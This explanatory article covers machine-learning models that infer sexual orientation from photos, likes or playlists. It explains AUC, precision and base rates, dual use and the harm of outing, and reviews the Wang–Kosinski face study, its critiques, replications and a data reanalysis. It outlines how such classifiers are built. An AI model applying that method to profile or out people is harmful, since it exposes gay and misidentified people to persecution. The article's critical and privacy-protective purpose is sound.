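# Models that infer sexual orientation: discrimination, outing, and declared versus actual orientation

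## What is an attribute-inference model, and why is it called dual-use?

Attribute inference means using data about a person to guess a characteristic they have not disclosed. An attribute-inference model is a computer program that makes such guesses after training on examples. The characteristic may be age, religion or political opinion, and the data may be anything that varies with it. Sexual orientation is a common example. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting the users of recommender systems (the software that suggests films or songs), lists it with gender, location and political views among the things an outsider can try to infer from the films a person has rated or the pages they have liked. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), a paper on public music playlists, cites earlier work on attribute inference from Facebook likes, friendship networks, emoji and records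 of video-game play.

Security researchers treat attribute inference as a kind of attack. In the notation of *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), a person's record consists of *u*, the features that are not sensitive, and *v*, the ones that are. The attacker observes *u* and tries to infer *v*. Success depends on Pr(*v*), how common a given value of *v* is in the population, and Pr(*v*|*u*), how likely that value is once the attacker knows *u*. For sexual orientation, estimates of both usually come from people who have said what their orientation is.

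### From a declared label to a flag

The method is ordinary. The best-known example is a 2017 study of dating-site photographs by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the deep-learning school fast.ai, wrote that the study's approach was the first technique in the school's introductory course.

A developer starts with data about many people, each of whom has a declared label, meaning the orientation recorded from something they stated or entered, such as a profile field. Feng and colleagues describe the same pattern in recommender systems, social media and mobile apps, where attackers gather data from users who have disclosed the attribute and train a model on it.

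Next the developer turns each person's data into numbers, called features. Page likes become a 1 for every page the person liked and a 0 for every page they did not. For a photograph, the developer typically uses a neural network that somebody else built to recognise faces. The network converts the picture into a list of several thousand numbers, none of which need correspond to anything with a name, such as a jaw or a beard.

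Training then produces a classifier, a formula that takes in the features and returns a score. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The computer adjusts the weights until people labelled gay tend to score higher than people labelled straight. Nobody specifies which features should matter, so anything that differs between the two groups can pick up weight, such as a favourite singer, a pair of glasses or the angle of the camera. Because a formula can fit the quirks of its training examples, the developer tests it on people held back from training. Those people come from the same pool and also declared an orientation.

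The classifier is now ready for someone new. The operator supplies that person's features and gets back a score, usually between 0 and 1. The person need not have declared anything or know that the model exists. (An older form of the attack aims only at people whose records were in the training data: the attacker fills in each possible value of the missing attribute and tests which completed record matches one in the data.)

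A model's score only ranks people. To turn scores into labels, the operator picks a threshold, and the model flags anyone who scores above it as gay. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) describes this step as compressing a continuous signal into a go/no-go decision. Raising the threshold makes the model miss more gay people but wrongly flag fewer straight people.

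### Why an AUC of 0.81 does not mean 81% correct

An invented example shows how the usual measures relate to each other. A model scores 100 people, of whom 10 are gay and 90 are straight. The base rate, the share of the group that has the characteristic, is 10%. The operator tries three score thresholds.

| Threshold | Gay people flagged | Straight people flagged | Precision | Recall | Classified correctly |
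|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Middle | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 28% | 70% | 79% |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 18% | 90% | 59% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are gay. At the middle threshold, the model flags 25 people and 7 of them are gay, so precision is 7/25, or 28%. Recall is the share of gay people whom the model flags, here 7 of 10. The last column shows accuracy in the usual sense, which is the share of all people the model classifies correctly. Here that is 79 of 100, made up of the 7 gay people it flags and the 72 straight people it doesn't.

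Google's *Classification*, a lesson for programmers, defines AUC, short for "area under the curve", as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The invented group has 10 × 90 = 900 possible pairs of one gay person and one straight person. If the gay person has the higher score in 729 of those pairs, the AUC is 729/900, or 0.81. A model that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one 1.0.

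So the 81% is a share of pairs, each containing exactly one gay person. Real use is harder because the operator looks at one person at a time, with no guarantee that anyone in view is gay. The share of correct answers then depends on the threshold and the base rate as well as on the model. All three rows of the table describe the same model, with an AUC of 0.81, yet the share of people classified correctly runs from 59% to 90%. The face study had described an AUC of 0.91 as 91% accuracy, a use of the word that Howard called "quite misleading" for this reason.

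Accuracy alone can be misleading. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 90 of the 100 people in the example but would find no one who is gay. Google's guide to these measures gives a more extreme example, in which 1% of cases are positive and a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. In their *Author Note*, a commentary on the face study last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang accept that the same arithmetic applies to their work, since calling everyone straight would be right about 93% of the time. They reply that beating this rule was never the goal, and they are right about that. At the high threshold in the table, half of the people flagged are gay, compared with one in ten in the whole group. That is a large gain for someone compiling a list of suspects, even though the model classifies no more people correctly than the rule that flags nobody.

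The base rate affects precision just as much as the threshold does. Suppose 50 of the 100 people were gay and 50 were straight, and the middle threshold still flagged seven in ten of the gay people and one in five of the straight people. The model would flag 35 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so precision would rise from 28% to 78%, even though the model and its AUC would be the same.

AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* illustrates this with two imaginary models of flood risk. One gives every house that later floods a probability of 0.51 and every house that stays dry 0.49, while the other spreads its estimates from 0.99 down to 0.01. Both have a perfect AUC. So even when a model's AUC is high, a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the person has the inferred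 attribute. AUC does not account for how much harm a mistake does or who is harmed.

### What "dual-use" means

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to convey that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it for goods with both civilian and military applications. A looser sense has also developed, covering any technology whose main purpose is good, or at least not bad, but which someone can also use for a harmful purpose that its developers did not intend. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that the two meanings conflict and that there is no standard definition for AI. The looser sense applies to models that infer sexual orientation,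 since they have little to do with the military.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use more narrowly, for research on language technology, as the malicious reuse of artefacts developed without harmful intent. "Malicious" here means harming any group in society, particularly marginalised groups. The definition excludes unintended harms and tools whose primary use is already harmful, and the paper gives software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend as an example of such a tool. Both exclusions make the definition an awkward fit for orientation models. Howard describes a recommendation system that learns, without its developers noticing, to show products aimed at gay customers to someone who cannot be open about their orientation. This could expose the person even though nobody acted maliciously. And anyone who thinks that software for picking out gay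 people has no acceptable primary use would reject the label "dual-use", because it implies that there are legitimate uses.

Models that infer sexual orientation have some legitimate uses. A lender or employer that wants to check whether its software treats gay applicants worse needs to know, at least roughly, which applicants are gay. It seldom has that information, but it could use inferred orientation instead. Health and population researchers have a similar problem because many datasets don't record orientation. They could use estimates to compare rates of illness or use of services between groups. Errors about individuals would do less damage in that research, provided the researchers knew the size and direction of the errors.

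These models can also show people what their data reveals. Kosinski and Wang present their own work as a warning, and they say that Facebook stopped making likes publicly visible by default within weeks of a 2013 paper by Kosinski on what likes disclose. Howard gives that paper at least part of the credit for the change. Designers of privacy protections need such models too. Feng and colleagues set out to alter a recommender system's internal data until an attacker's classifier could do no better than chance, and testing whether that has worked requires running the attack.

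The same technology can be used to harm people. A government can single them out for surveillance or arrest, an employer or landlord can quietly turn them away, and anybody with the output can expose them. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, attributes the problem to the gap between what the scientists who design an application intend and what its later users intend. He compares models that infer sexual orientation with those that predict depression from social media posts, which can serve the common good or unjust social sorting.

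With sexual orientation, the beneficial and harmful uses overlap almost completely. An auditor checking for discrimination and a secret policeman would both start from the same file of names and scores. The auditor would average the scores over groups and could then delete the names, whereas the policeman would sort the file and target the people with the highest scores first. Nothing in the model makes it better suited to the first use than the second, so any safeguard has to come from outside it, by controlling who holds the scores and what they may do with them.

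### Outing, and control over who knows

A person is out in a particular setting if they have disclosed their orientation there. Many people are out to friends but not to parents, or at home but not at work. Outing someone means revealing their orientation to others without their consent. People have done this to discredit rivals and, occasionally, to embarrass public figures they regarded as hypocrites.

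Kosinski and Wang write that control over when and to whom one reveals one's orientation is crucial for safety and well-being. Gay people still suffer physical and psychological abuse from governments, neighbours and their own families. Many countries criminalise same-sex sexual behaviour, and in some places the penalty is death. Someone who is not out may therefore have judged in which settings it is safe to be open, and outing them overrides that judgement. Outing is also very hard to undo, because a family or an employer will not forget what they have learned.

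Attribute inference weakens this control. A person can ordinarily protect a secret by leaving the profile field blank and telling only people they trust. But a model can guess the secret from photographs, likes or playlists that the person shared for other reasons. Even if the guess is wrong, a hostile official or relative may act on it, so straight people whom the model flags by mistake are also at risk.

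The main difficulty is that the model is trained on data from people who declared an orientation, but it mostly endangers people who did not. Even a carefully measured good result on the first group does not establish how well the model would work on the second.

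## What did the studies of faces find, and what were the models reading?

Most arguments about inferring sexual orientation from photographs go back to a Stanford study of dating-site users, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans...*, which Wang and Kosinski released online in 2017 and published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018. They reported that a simple classifier could tell gay from straight users much better than chance, and suggested that it was partly using face shape, which hormones might have influenced before birth. Two later researchers replicated the first result with their own photographs, though with lower scores for men, but the explanation is still disputed.

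### The dating-site experiment

Wang and Kosinski took their photographs from public profiles on an unnamed US dating site. They labelled users' sexual orientation from the gender users gave for themselves and the gender they were looking for. They kept only white users aged 18 to 40, and only photographs that showed a single, unobstructed face turned towards the camera. They also paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the pictures, and kept a user only if at least four of six workers agreed with the user's stated gender. Dan Simpson (2017), in *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones*, objected that this step could exclude butch lesbians and feminine gay men. The final set had 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, about half of them gay.

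The study used a ready-made face-recognition network, VGG-Face, trained to tell 2,622 celebrities apart. VGG-Face turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard compression technique, reduced these to 500 by keeping the combinations that varied most between photographs. Two logistic regressions, one for men and one for women, then turned a weighted sum of the 500 numbers into a probability that the person was gay.

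The researchers used 20-fold cross-validation to test the classifier on people it had not seen. They split the people into 20 groups, fitted the formula to 19 groups, and scored the people in the twentieth. They repeated this until they had scored every group.

With one photograph per person, the AUC (the share of gay-straight pairs ranked correctly) was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Averaging several photographs cancels out accidents such as an odd shadow, but not habits. Someone who usually wears glasses or takes selfies outdoors will probably do so in most of the five pictures. So the AUC would rise whether the classifier relied on stable facial features or on habits like these.

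Mechanical Turk workers who looked at the same kind of pairs did worse than the classifier, scoring 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. The paper concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on misleading uses of data, pointed out that the comparison was unfair because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs and the judges had no practice. People may see a baseball cap or sideburns and still not know how far each should shift their guess or how to combine them, which computers do well. The result therefore shows that a trained classifier guessed better than untrained people, and it could have done so using only features that people can see.

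### The Facebook test

People choose dating-site photographs to attract partners, so those pictures might be unusually revealing. Wang and Kosinski therefore tried their classifier on Facebook photographs of gay men, identified by their stated interest in men and their likes of pages popular with gay men. When they paired a gay man from Facebook with a straight man from the dating site, the classifier gave the gay man the higher score 74% of the time. In their author note, Kosinski and Wang cite this as evidence that the dating-site pictures were no more revealing than Facebook ones.

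The test included no straight Facebook users, so we can't tell from it whether the classifier was responding to the men's orientation or to the website their photographs came from. Facebook photographs might get higher scores than dating-site photographs because of lighting or cropping. Straight men on Facebook would then also outscore straight men on the dating site, and if they did so just as often, the 74% would not be evidence that the classifier detects orientation. The test also can't show how many straight Facebook users the classifier would wrongly label gay, which anyone who wanted to use it on Facebook would need to know.

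### The case for face shape

According to prenatal hormone theory, male fetuses exposed to unusually low levels of androgens (hormones such as testosterone), and female fetuses exposed to unusually high levels, are more likely to grow up to be gay. Androgens also affect how the face develops, so the theory predicts that gay men will have slightly more feminine faces than straight men, and lesbians slightly more masculine faces than straight women.

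Wang and Kosinski looked for this pattern by averaging the faces their classifier rated most and least likely to be gay. Among men, the average "gay" face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the "straight" one. Among women, the average "lesbian" face had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the "straight" one.

They also built a second classifier that used only facial geometry. Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, marks 83 points on each face, 19 along the outline and the rest tracing the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. The classifier used the distances between points, scaled by the distance between the eyes, so it had no direct information about skin tone, make-up or background. With five photographs per person, its AUC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. With the outline alone, the AUC was 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. They particularly emphasized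 the outline result because people cannot easily change the outline of their face.

This is the best evidence for the face-shape explanation, but the average faces come from the extremes of the sample. The Calling Bullshit case study noted that the authors made each composite from the 100 faces the classifier was most sure about, and each outline from 500. That exaggerates whatever differences exist. As a control, the case study proposed splitting all the photographs into two groups at random, training a classifier to tell them apart, and making composites of its most confident cases. If those composites also looked different from each other, the original ones would be weak evidence for face-shape differences.

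The link to hormones is weaker still. Even a real difference in face shape could have other causes, such as genes that affect both faces and orientation, or differences in diet and exercise that change the width of the face. The study was also a weak test of the prenatal hormone theory, because if the faces had turned out to be the same shape, supporters could have replied that prenatal hormones mainly affect behaviour. Calling Bullshit quotes the 2017 version of the paper as claiming "strong support" for the theory. Kosinski and Wang have since written more modestly that their findings are consistent with the theory but do not prove it, and that they did not design the study to test it.

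### The case for self-presentation

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the first classifier used more than bone structure. Kosinski and Wang themselves list differences in style between the composite faces. The lesbian composite has less eye make-up, darker hair, a higher neckline and less of a smile than the straight female one. Shadows on the foreheads of straight men and lesbians suggest baseball caps. The dispute is about how accurate the classifier would be without these cues.

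*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* argued that little of the classifier's accuracy might remain once grooming and lifestyle were accounted for. It was written by Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked on machine learning at Google, and Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who studied first impressions of faces. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions, including ones about gender, orientation, make-up, glasses, beards and working outdoors. They then tested how often the other answers alone could identify the lesbian in a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman. This measure is equivalent to AUC, so the results can be compared with the photograph classifier's 0.71 for women.

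Their simplest rule for guessing which of two women was straight was to pick the one who wore eyeshadow, or toss a coin if both or neither wore it. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up in general, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%.

Height, which a person cannot choose, was a much worse predictor of orientation, even though it differed on average between the groups. About 2% of the lesbians in the survey were over six feet tall, compared with 0.5% of the straight women. But given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the taller one was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, because nearly all the women in both groups were under six feet.

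The survey results also pointed to everyday explanations for features that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. The gay male composite had a fainter beard, which they suggested might reflect low androgen exposure. In the survey, straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference disappeared in one group of men in their forties. Fashion could easily produce that pattern, whereas an effect that began in the womb should not disappear at 40.

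These results show that presentation is enough to reach about 70% for women. They do not show that the classifier relied on it, since two methods can reach the same score using different information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also gave no equivalent figure for men, so their survey does not explain the paper's most striking result, the photograph classifier's much higher score of 0.81 for men.

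They argued that camera angle could explain the geometry classifier's results. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, and one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women high, while gay men and lesbians hold it level, the average faces in the photographs will differ in the way the hormone theory predicts, even if the real faces do not. As evidence, they pointed to the nostrils, which show more when the camera is low. The nostrils are more prominent in the straight male composite than in the gay male one, and in the lesbian composite than in the straight female one.

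The numbers produced by VGG-Face, the face-recognition network, contain plenty of information about expression and pose, even though it was trained to match many photographs of each celebrity, in different poses and lighting, to one person. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite experiments that showed this, by Tom White, a researcher at Victoria University in New Zealand. Using only those numbers, White could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time. He could also pick out every face that was turned to the right in a set of 576 test images.

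### Two replications

*A Replication Study* (2018), Leuner's master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating sites. Unlike the original, it included people from many countries and several racial groups. Dawei Wang, who was not connected with the original study, ran another replication at Northwestern University with 31,762 photographs from a US dating site. He described it in a dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), and published it as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Both replications used VGG-Face and logistic regression, as the original had.

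| Study | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, several photos | Women, several photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 (five) | 0.83 (five) |
| Leuner | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 (three) | 0.88 (three) |
| Dawei Wang | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 (five) | 0.73 (five) |

All the scores are well above 0.5, so the basic finding does not depend on one website or one research team. Kosinski and Wang count both studies as successful replications. But the scores vary a good deal. The original classifier did better on men than on women, while both replications did better on women when they used one photograph. A signal that came mainly from biology should vary less, although differences between the samples could also explain the variation. Leuner suggests, for example, that the straight transgender women in his sample may have made the female groups easier to separate.

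Leuner's figures may be too low or too high for other reasons. His thesis describes calculating AUC after converting each score into a yes or a no, which discards the ranking and usually lowers the result. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, his 0.68 and 0.77 would correspond to ordinary AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.85. The figures could also be too high, because he describes splitting the data at random and does not mention keeping each person's photographs together, a precaution Dawei Wang took. If the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, a network built to recognise individuals would have had an unfair advantage.

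The labels in Leuner's data also closely match the sites the photographs came from. All of the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site. About 90% of the photographs he downloaded of gay men came from a site for gay men, and about 93% of those of gay women came from a site for gay women. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting which site a picture came from. The sites might attract different nationalities or process photographs differently, and Leuner suggests that their image compression may have left traces. Dawei Wang's study avoids this problem because all of its photographs came from the same site.

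### What happened when they changed the pictures

Both researchers repeated the experiment and also tried to find out what the classifier was using. Leuner began with beards and glasses. In his sample, 57% of straight men had facial hair, compared with 44% of gay men. He selected photographs so that exactly half of each group had it, and retrained the classifier. The AUC for men fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so beards alone cannot explain the result. He did the same for glasses and again got 0.67, but gay and straight men in his sample were equally likely to wear glasses, so balancing them removed little that the classifier could have used. Among women, 20% of gay women wore glasses but only 4% of straight women did, which was too few for him to run the test.

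Leuner next looked at head angle. The abstract of his thesis reports no correlation with orientation, but the detailed results show weak correlations, nearly all of them statistically significant. The largest was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to the side. For the up-and-down angle, which matters most to the camera argument, the correlation was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. These differences were small, especially for men, but they were in the direction that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had predicted, with straight women photographed from higher up than gay women, and gay men from slightly higher up than straight men. However, Leuner had already discarded photographs with large up-and-down or sideways angles, and he tested each angle separately, so his results do not show how much a classifier could get from all three together.

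The camera argument had come with photographs of its three authors, each posing once in a stereotypically straight style and once in a stereotypically gay one, with changes to glasses, facial hair or make-up, and camera angle. Leuner ran his three classifiers on these six pictures, and every classifier gave both pictures of a person the same label. He calculated that this would happen by chance only once in 512 times, treating each label as an independent coin toss. Three people are too few to settle much, and the result doesn't show that the classifiers relied on facial features. One of them received only a heavily blurred image with no facial features, and it was just as consistent as the others. It may have relied only on lighting, backgrounds and clothes, which were similar in both pictures of each person.

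Leuner shrank each cropped photograph to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, too coarse to show an eye or a jaw. Using one grid per person, the blurred-image classifier scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. The geometry classifier, which used shapes but no colours, scored 0.62 and 0.72, so colour alone worked about as well as shape alone. Differences between the websites, or between the racial mixes of their users, might account for some of this.

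Leuner's results for facial geometry also fit poorly with those of the 2017 study, in which the outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other part. In Leuner's study, the eyes were the best predictor, the outline was among the weakest, and the men's noses had no predictive value. If hormones shaped the jaw and nose enough for a classifier to detect the effect, those features should have been strong predictors in both samples.

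Dawei Wang tested more systematically what information in the pictures a classifier could use. He covered the centre of each photograph with a rectangle that grew in 29 steps, and retrained the classifier at each step. In a separate experiment, he gradually blurred the photographs until each was a single colour. He also trained a classifier on just 12 measurements of each picture, covering facial expression, head angle, glasses and whether the eyes were open. The table gives the AUCs, with each person's scores averaged over all their photographs.

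| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cropped photograph | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| The photograph with its central half covered | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| A thin border, 3.3% of the photograph | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| One average colour | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Twelve measurements of expression, pose, glasses and eyes | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Models still did better than chance using only a border that thin, with almost no face in it, or an average colour, which contains no shapes. People's choice of setting, lighting or editing must therefore carry some information about their orientation, but the amount is modest. An AUC of 0.57 means that the average scores of the two groups are only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, assuming bell-shaped scores, though the dissertation calls the effects large. The figures in the table also can't be added or subtracted to find the share due to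 the face, because the same information can appear in several places, as when sunlight brightens both a cheek and the wall behind it.

Brightness is the only feature for which the evidence favours one explanation. In the original study, the faces of men whom the classifier rated as more likely to be gay were slightly brighter (a correlation of 0.19). Wang and Kosinski noted that testosterone can darken the skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noted that straight men in their survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, where they would get a tan. Simpson suggested that gay men were using Instagram filters.

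If the difference in brightness came from skin, whether through hormones or sunshine, it should appear mainly on the face. Dawei Wang measured the brightness of the face and the background separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gay men's faces averaged 0.443 and straight men's 0.426, a difference of 0.017. The backgrounds averaged 0.415 and 0.397, a difference of 0.018, so the whole picture was brighter, not just the skin. Lesbians, by contrast, had slightly darker faces and backgrounds than straight women. This points to lighting, location or editing, though the measurements don't show which, or whether people made the choice deliberately.

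Dawei Wang's results suggest that masking or blurring a face before posting a picture would remove only some of the information about sexual orientation, because not all of it is in the shape of the face. He concludes that individuals cannot be expected to protect themselves and that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting them.

### What a controlled test would look like

These findings do not rule out a role for face shape. Covering the centre of the photographs lowered Dawei Wang's scores, as expected if the face matters, but it also hid smiles and make-up. He concludes that dating photographs are unsuitable for answering the question and that shape and presentation probably both contribute. A proper test would require photographing gay and straight volunteers in a laboratory, with the same camera, distance, lighting and expression, and with hair and background hidden.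 Calling Bullshit suggests going further and measuring faces in three dimensions, because how a face looks in a flat photograph always depends on both the shape of the head and the position of the camera.

There is some evidence of this kind about human judges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people did no better than chance when the photographs were well controlled. They also describe an early study in which people identified gay men from Facebook photographs 58% of the time when the men had posted the pictures themselves, but only 52% when friends had posted them. Other psychologists reject the idea that the above-chance results are due to better photographs of gay people. They re-examined the pictures from 61 of their own studies and found no significant difference in quality in 93% of them. This addresses the objection about picture quality, but photographs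 of equal quality can still differ in hairstyle or expression.

The closest controlled test of machines is a study of political orientation. Kosinski had reported in 2021 that a similar method could identify political orientation from dating and Facebook photographs with an AUC above 0.70, but those photographs had the same weakness as the ones in the sexual orientation study. For a 2024 paper in *American Psychologist*, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang instead photographed 591 people in a laboratory. The participants removed jewellery and make-up, tied back their hair and looked straight at the camera without expression.

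After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the participants' political views, barely above the 0.21 that human raters reached. Some information about a psychological trait therefore remained after most self-presentation was removed, which counts against the view that such classifiers detect only style. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. Political views are also a different trait from sexual orientation, so the result doesn't show how well orientation can be predicted. A similar result for orientation would not establish a hormonal cause either, because weight, diet and years of habit can also change a bare face.

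### Can anyone reproduce the original figures?

The original data also has problems, according to *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post from February 2023 or later on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. It presents a reanalysis of the anonymised data and code that Wang and Kosinski had made public, done by a psychologist, who asked to remain anonymous, and a collaborator.

Their first complaint concerns the number of people in the study. The authors analysed only about half of the photographs they had collected. They removed the rest in several steps, which included dropping some users at random to balance the groups' ages and sizes. Shuffling the full dataset and repeating these steps should therefore give slightly different numbers each time, and the published numbers should fall within their range. The reanalysts did this 5 million times and got between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men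 and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians. The paper reports 3,947 gay men, which is 47 below the range for men, and 3,441 lesbians, which is 319 below the range for women.

When the reanalysts repeated the exercise on the data and code available in February 2023, the results were the same after every shuffle but still did not match the paper. They concluded that somebody had sorted the original data by hand, and they allege that the data was "fudged". Gelman doubted that this was the only possible explanation, though he agreed that the paper's account of how the dataset was assembled did not seem quite right. The public file also differs from the one the authors analysed, because they removed some variables and added a small amount of random noise to others, including age, to protect the users' anonymity. Since the trimming depended on age, the noise could change who stayed in, but a gap of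 300 women seems large for a small amount of noise.

The second complaint is more serious. The reanalysts shuffled the data once, trimmed it and ran the classifier again. Every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the published values of 0.81 and 0.71.

This result is strange because shuffling should hardly matter. Logistic regression ignores the order of people in a file. A different order would change which users the trimming removed and which of the 20 groups each person fell into, but neither change should destroy a strong signal. One possible explanation is a mistake in the shuffling. If the labels and facial measurements were in separate tables, matched by row, then shuffling only one table would pair each person's label with somebody else's face. The AUC would then fall to about 0.5. With 200 gay and 200 straight people, it typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 by chance, so such a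 mistake would produce roughly what was found, scores below 0.57.

The shuffling may also have been correct, and the fault may lie in the public data or the original analysis. The post does not include the shuffling code, so readers cannot tell from it which explanation is right. An easy check would be to run the public code on the data as posted, then shuffle the data while keeping each person's label and measurements together, and run the code again. Gelman writes that he had not looked at the raw data or tried to run the code. Kosinski and Wang last updated their author note in March 2022, before the post appeared, and do not seem to have published a reply since.

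Leuner and Dawei Wang each collected their own photographs, so a fault in the original data could not have produced their results. The scores for men that made the original study famous, 0.81 with one photograph and 0.91 with several, are more open to doubt because neither replication reached them.

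## What does a declared orientation label measure?

The AUCs in the face studies measure how well a model's scores agree with what people entered on a website. This can differ from how well the scores agree with people's sexual orientation, depending on what "orientation" means and who is willing to put theirs in a profile.

### Attraction, behaviour and identity

Researchers usually define homosexuality by attraction (sexual or romantic), behaviour (whom people have sex with) or identity (the word people use for themselves), as the psychologist Ritch Savin-Williams explained in *Who's Gay?* (2006). Between 1% and 21% of the population counts as homosexual, depending on the definition. Gelman and colleagues rely on the same distinction, and also cite *The Social Organization of Sexuality*, a 1994 book on sexual practices in the United States by Edward Laumann and colleagues.

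Attraction, behavior and identity do not guarantee one another. In *Beyond Categories*, a study of how people judge attraction from faces, Bjornsdottir, Cheso and Rule point out that someone can feel same-sex attraction, or act on it, without identifying as gay, and can identify as gay before having any sexual experience. But they single out attraction, because it would be very unusual for a person to sincerely identify as gay without feeling any same-sex attraction.

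Mexico's statistics office asked about all three in its first national survey on the subject, conducted between August 2021 and January 2022. Interviewers gave each person a tablet and headphones for the sensitive questions, so only the respondent heard them. Gutiérrez and Rubli (2023) report the results in *Challenges for Measuring the LGBT+ Population and Homophobia in Mexico*.

| | Women | Men |
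|---|---|---|
| Have felt attracted to someone of the same sex | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Have had a same-sex sexual encounter | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Identify as non-heterosexual | 5.7% | 4.6% |

At least 60% of the women and more than half of the men who had felt same-sex attraction did not identify as non-heterosexual. Conversely, about a quarter or more of the women who identified as non-heterosexual had never had a same-sex encounter. However, the attraction question counts anyone who has ever felt same-sex attraction, so it does not distinguish a single crush at fifteen from lifelong, exclusively same-sex attraction.

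Surveys elsewhere show similar gaps. In the United States, a study by Gary Gates of the Williams Institute found that 3% of adults identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, while another 6% identified as heterosexual but had had a same-sex partner since the age of 18 (reported in Windy City Times, 2010). In a British national survey, about 2.5% of people identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual, and more than twice as many reported same-sex attraction and behaviour, according to *Why Our Sexual Identities and Sexual Behaviors Don't Always Line Up* (Lehmiller, 2018). *Prevalence and Stability of Sexual Orientation Components During Adolescence and Young Adulthood* (Savin-Williams and Ream, 2006) used a US survey that questioned young people three times over six years. The paper's estimates of non-heterosexuality ranged from 1% to 15%, and the highest was based on romantic attraction.

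In a footnote, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that about 6% of the 8,000 Americans they surveyed identified as homosexual, gay or lesbian, and 85% as heterosexual. The other 9% or so fit neither of the groups in the face studies. Among men, 10% reported some same-sex attraction, and among women, 20% did, but only about 4% of all respondents were attracted exclusively to their own sex. So roughly a third or more of those who identified as gay or lesbian did not report exclusively same-sex attraction. The rates of same-sex attraction and non-heterosexual identity are probably lower in the country as a whole, because the respondents were younger than the US population and younger people are more likely to report both.

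### What the dating site and Facebook recorded

Wang and Kosinski's dating-site labels come from the "looking for" field, which records whom a person hoped to meet on one website at the time they filled it in. This is closest to a measure of behaviour, and the field doesn't cover attraction or identity.

Bisexual people fit this scheme worst. Kosinski and Wang acknowledge that they did not test whether a model could recognise bisexual people, and that some users in their gay and straight groups may have been bisexual. A bisexual woman would have been labelled straight if she was looking for a boyfriend when they collected the data, and lesbian if she was looking for a girlfriend. The problem is probably larger for women. Gelman and colleagues cite a review suggesting that bisexuality may be the most common form of same-sex orientation among women.

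A gay man who is not out may have no dating profile, or may have one that says he is looking for women. Kosinski and Wang reply that people who choose to seek partners on a dating site have little incentive to lie about their orientation. This is convincing for the gay group, because a straight man gains nothing by advertising for men, but less convincing for the straight group, because a man who is not out may sincerely want a wife or may worry that a colleague will see his profile. Kosinski and Wang add that correcting any wrong labels would most likely raise the model's accuracy, which is true only if the model tends to place the mislabelled people in the group they belong in.

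A profile entry can also stop matching what the person would say today. Bjornsdottir and colleagues found this by accident when they recruited people for part of their study through Prolific, a paid survey website, and admitted only those who had told the site they were not heterosexual. At the end, seven of the 62 participants (11%) described themselves as heterosexual. They may have changed their minds, ticked the wrong box or given whichever answer they thought would qualify them for more paid work. Nobody has published a similar check on the dating-site users.

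For the Facebook test, Wang and Kosinski set a stricter rule. They counted a man as gay if he had stated an interest in men and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay" and "Gay and fabulous". About 900 white men qualified. Few straight men would meet both conditions by accident, so the label is probably correct for nearly all of the men it covers. But it leaves out gay men who keep the "interested in" field blank or like fewer than two such pages, including some who are out to their friends. A bisexual man who met both conditions would count as gay.

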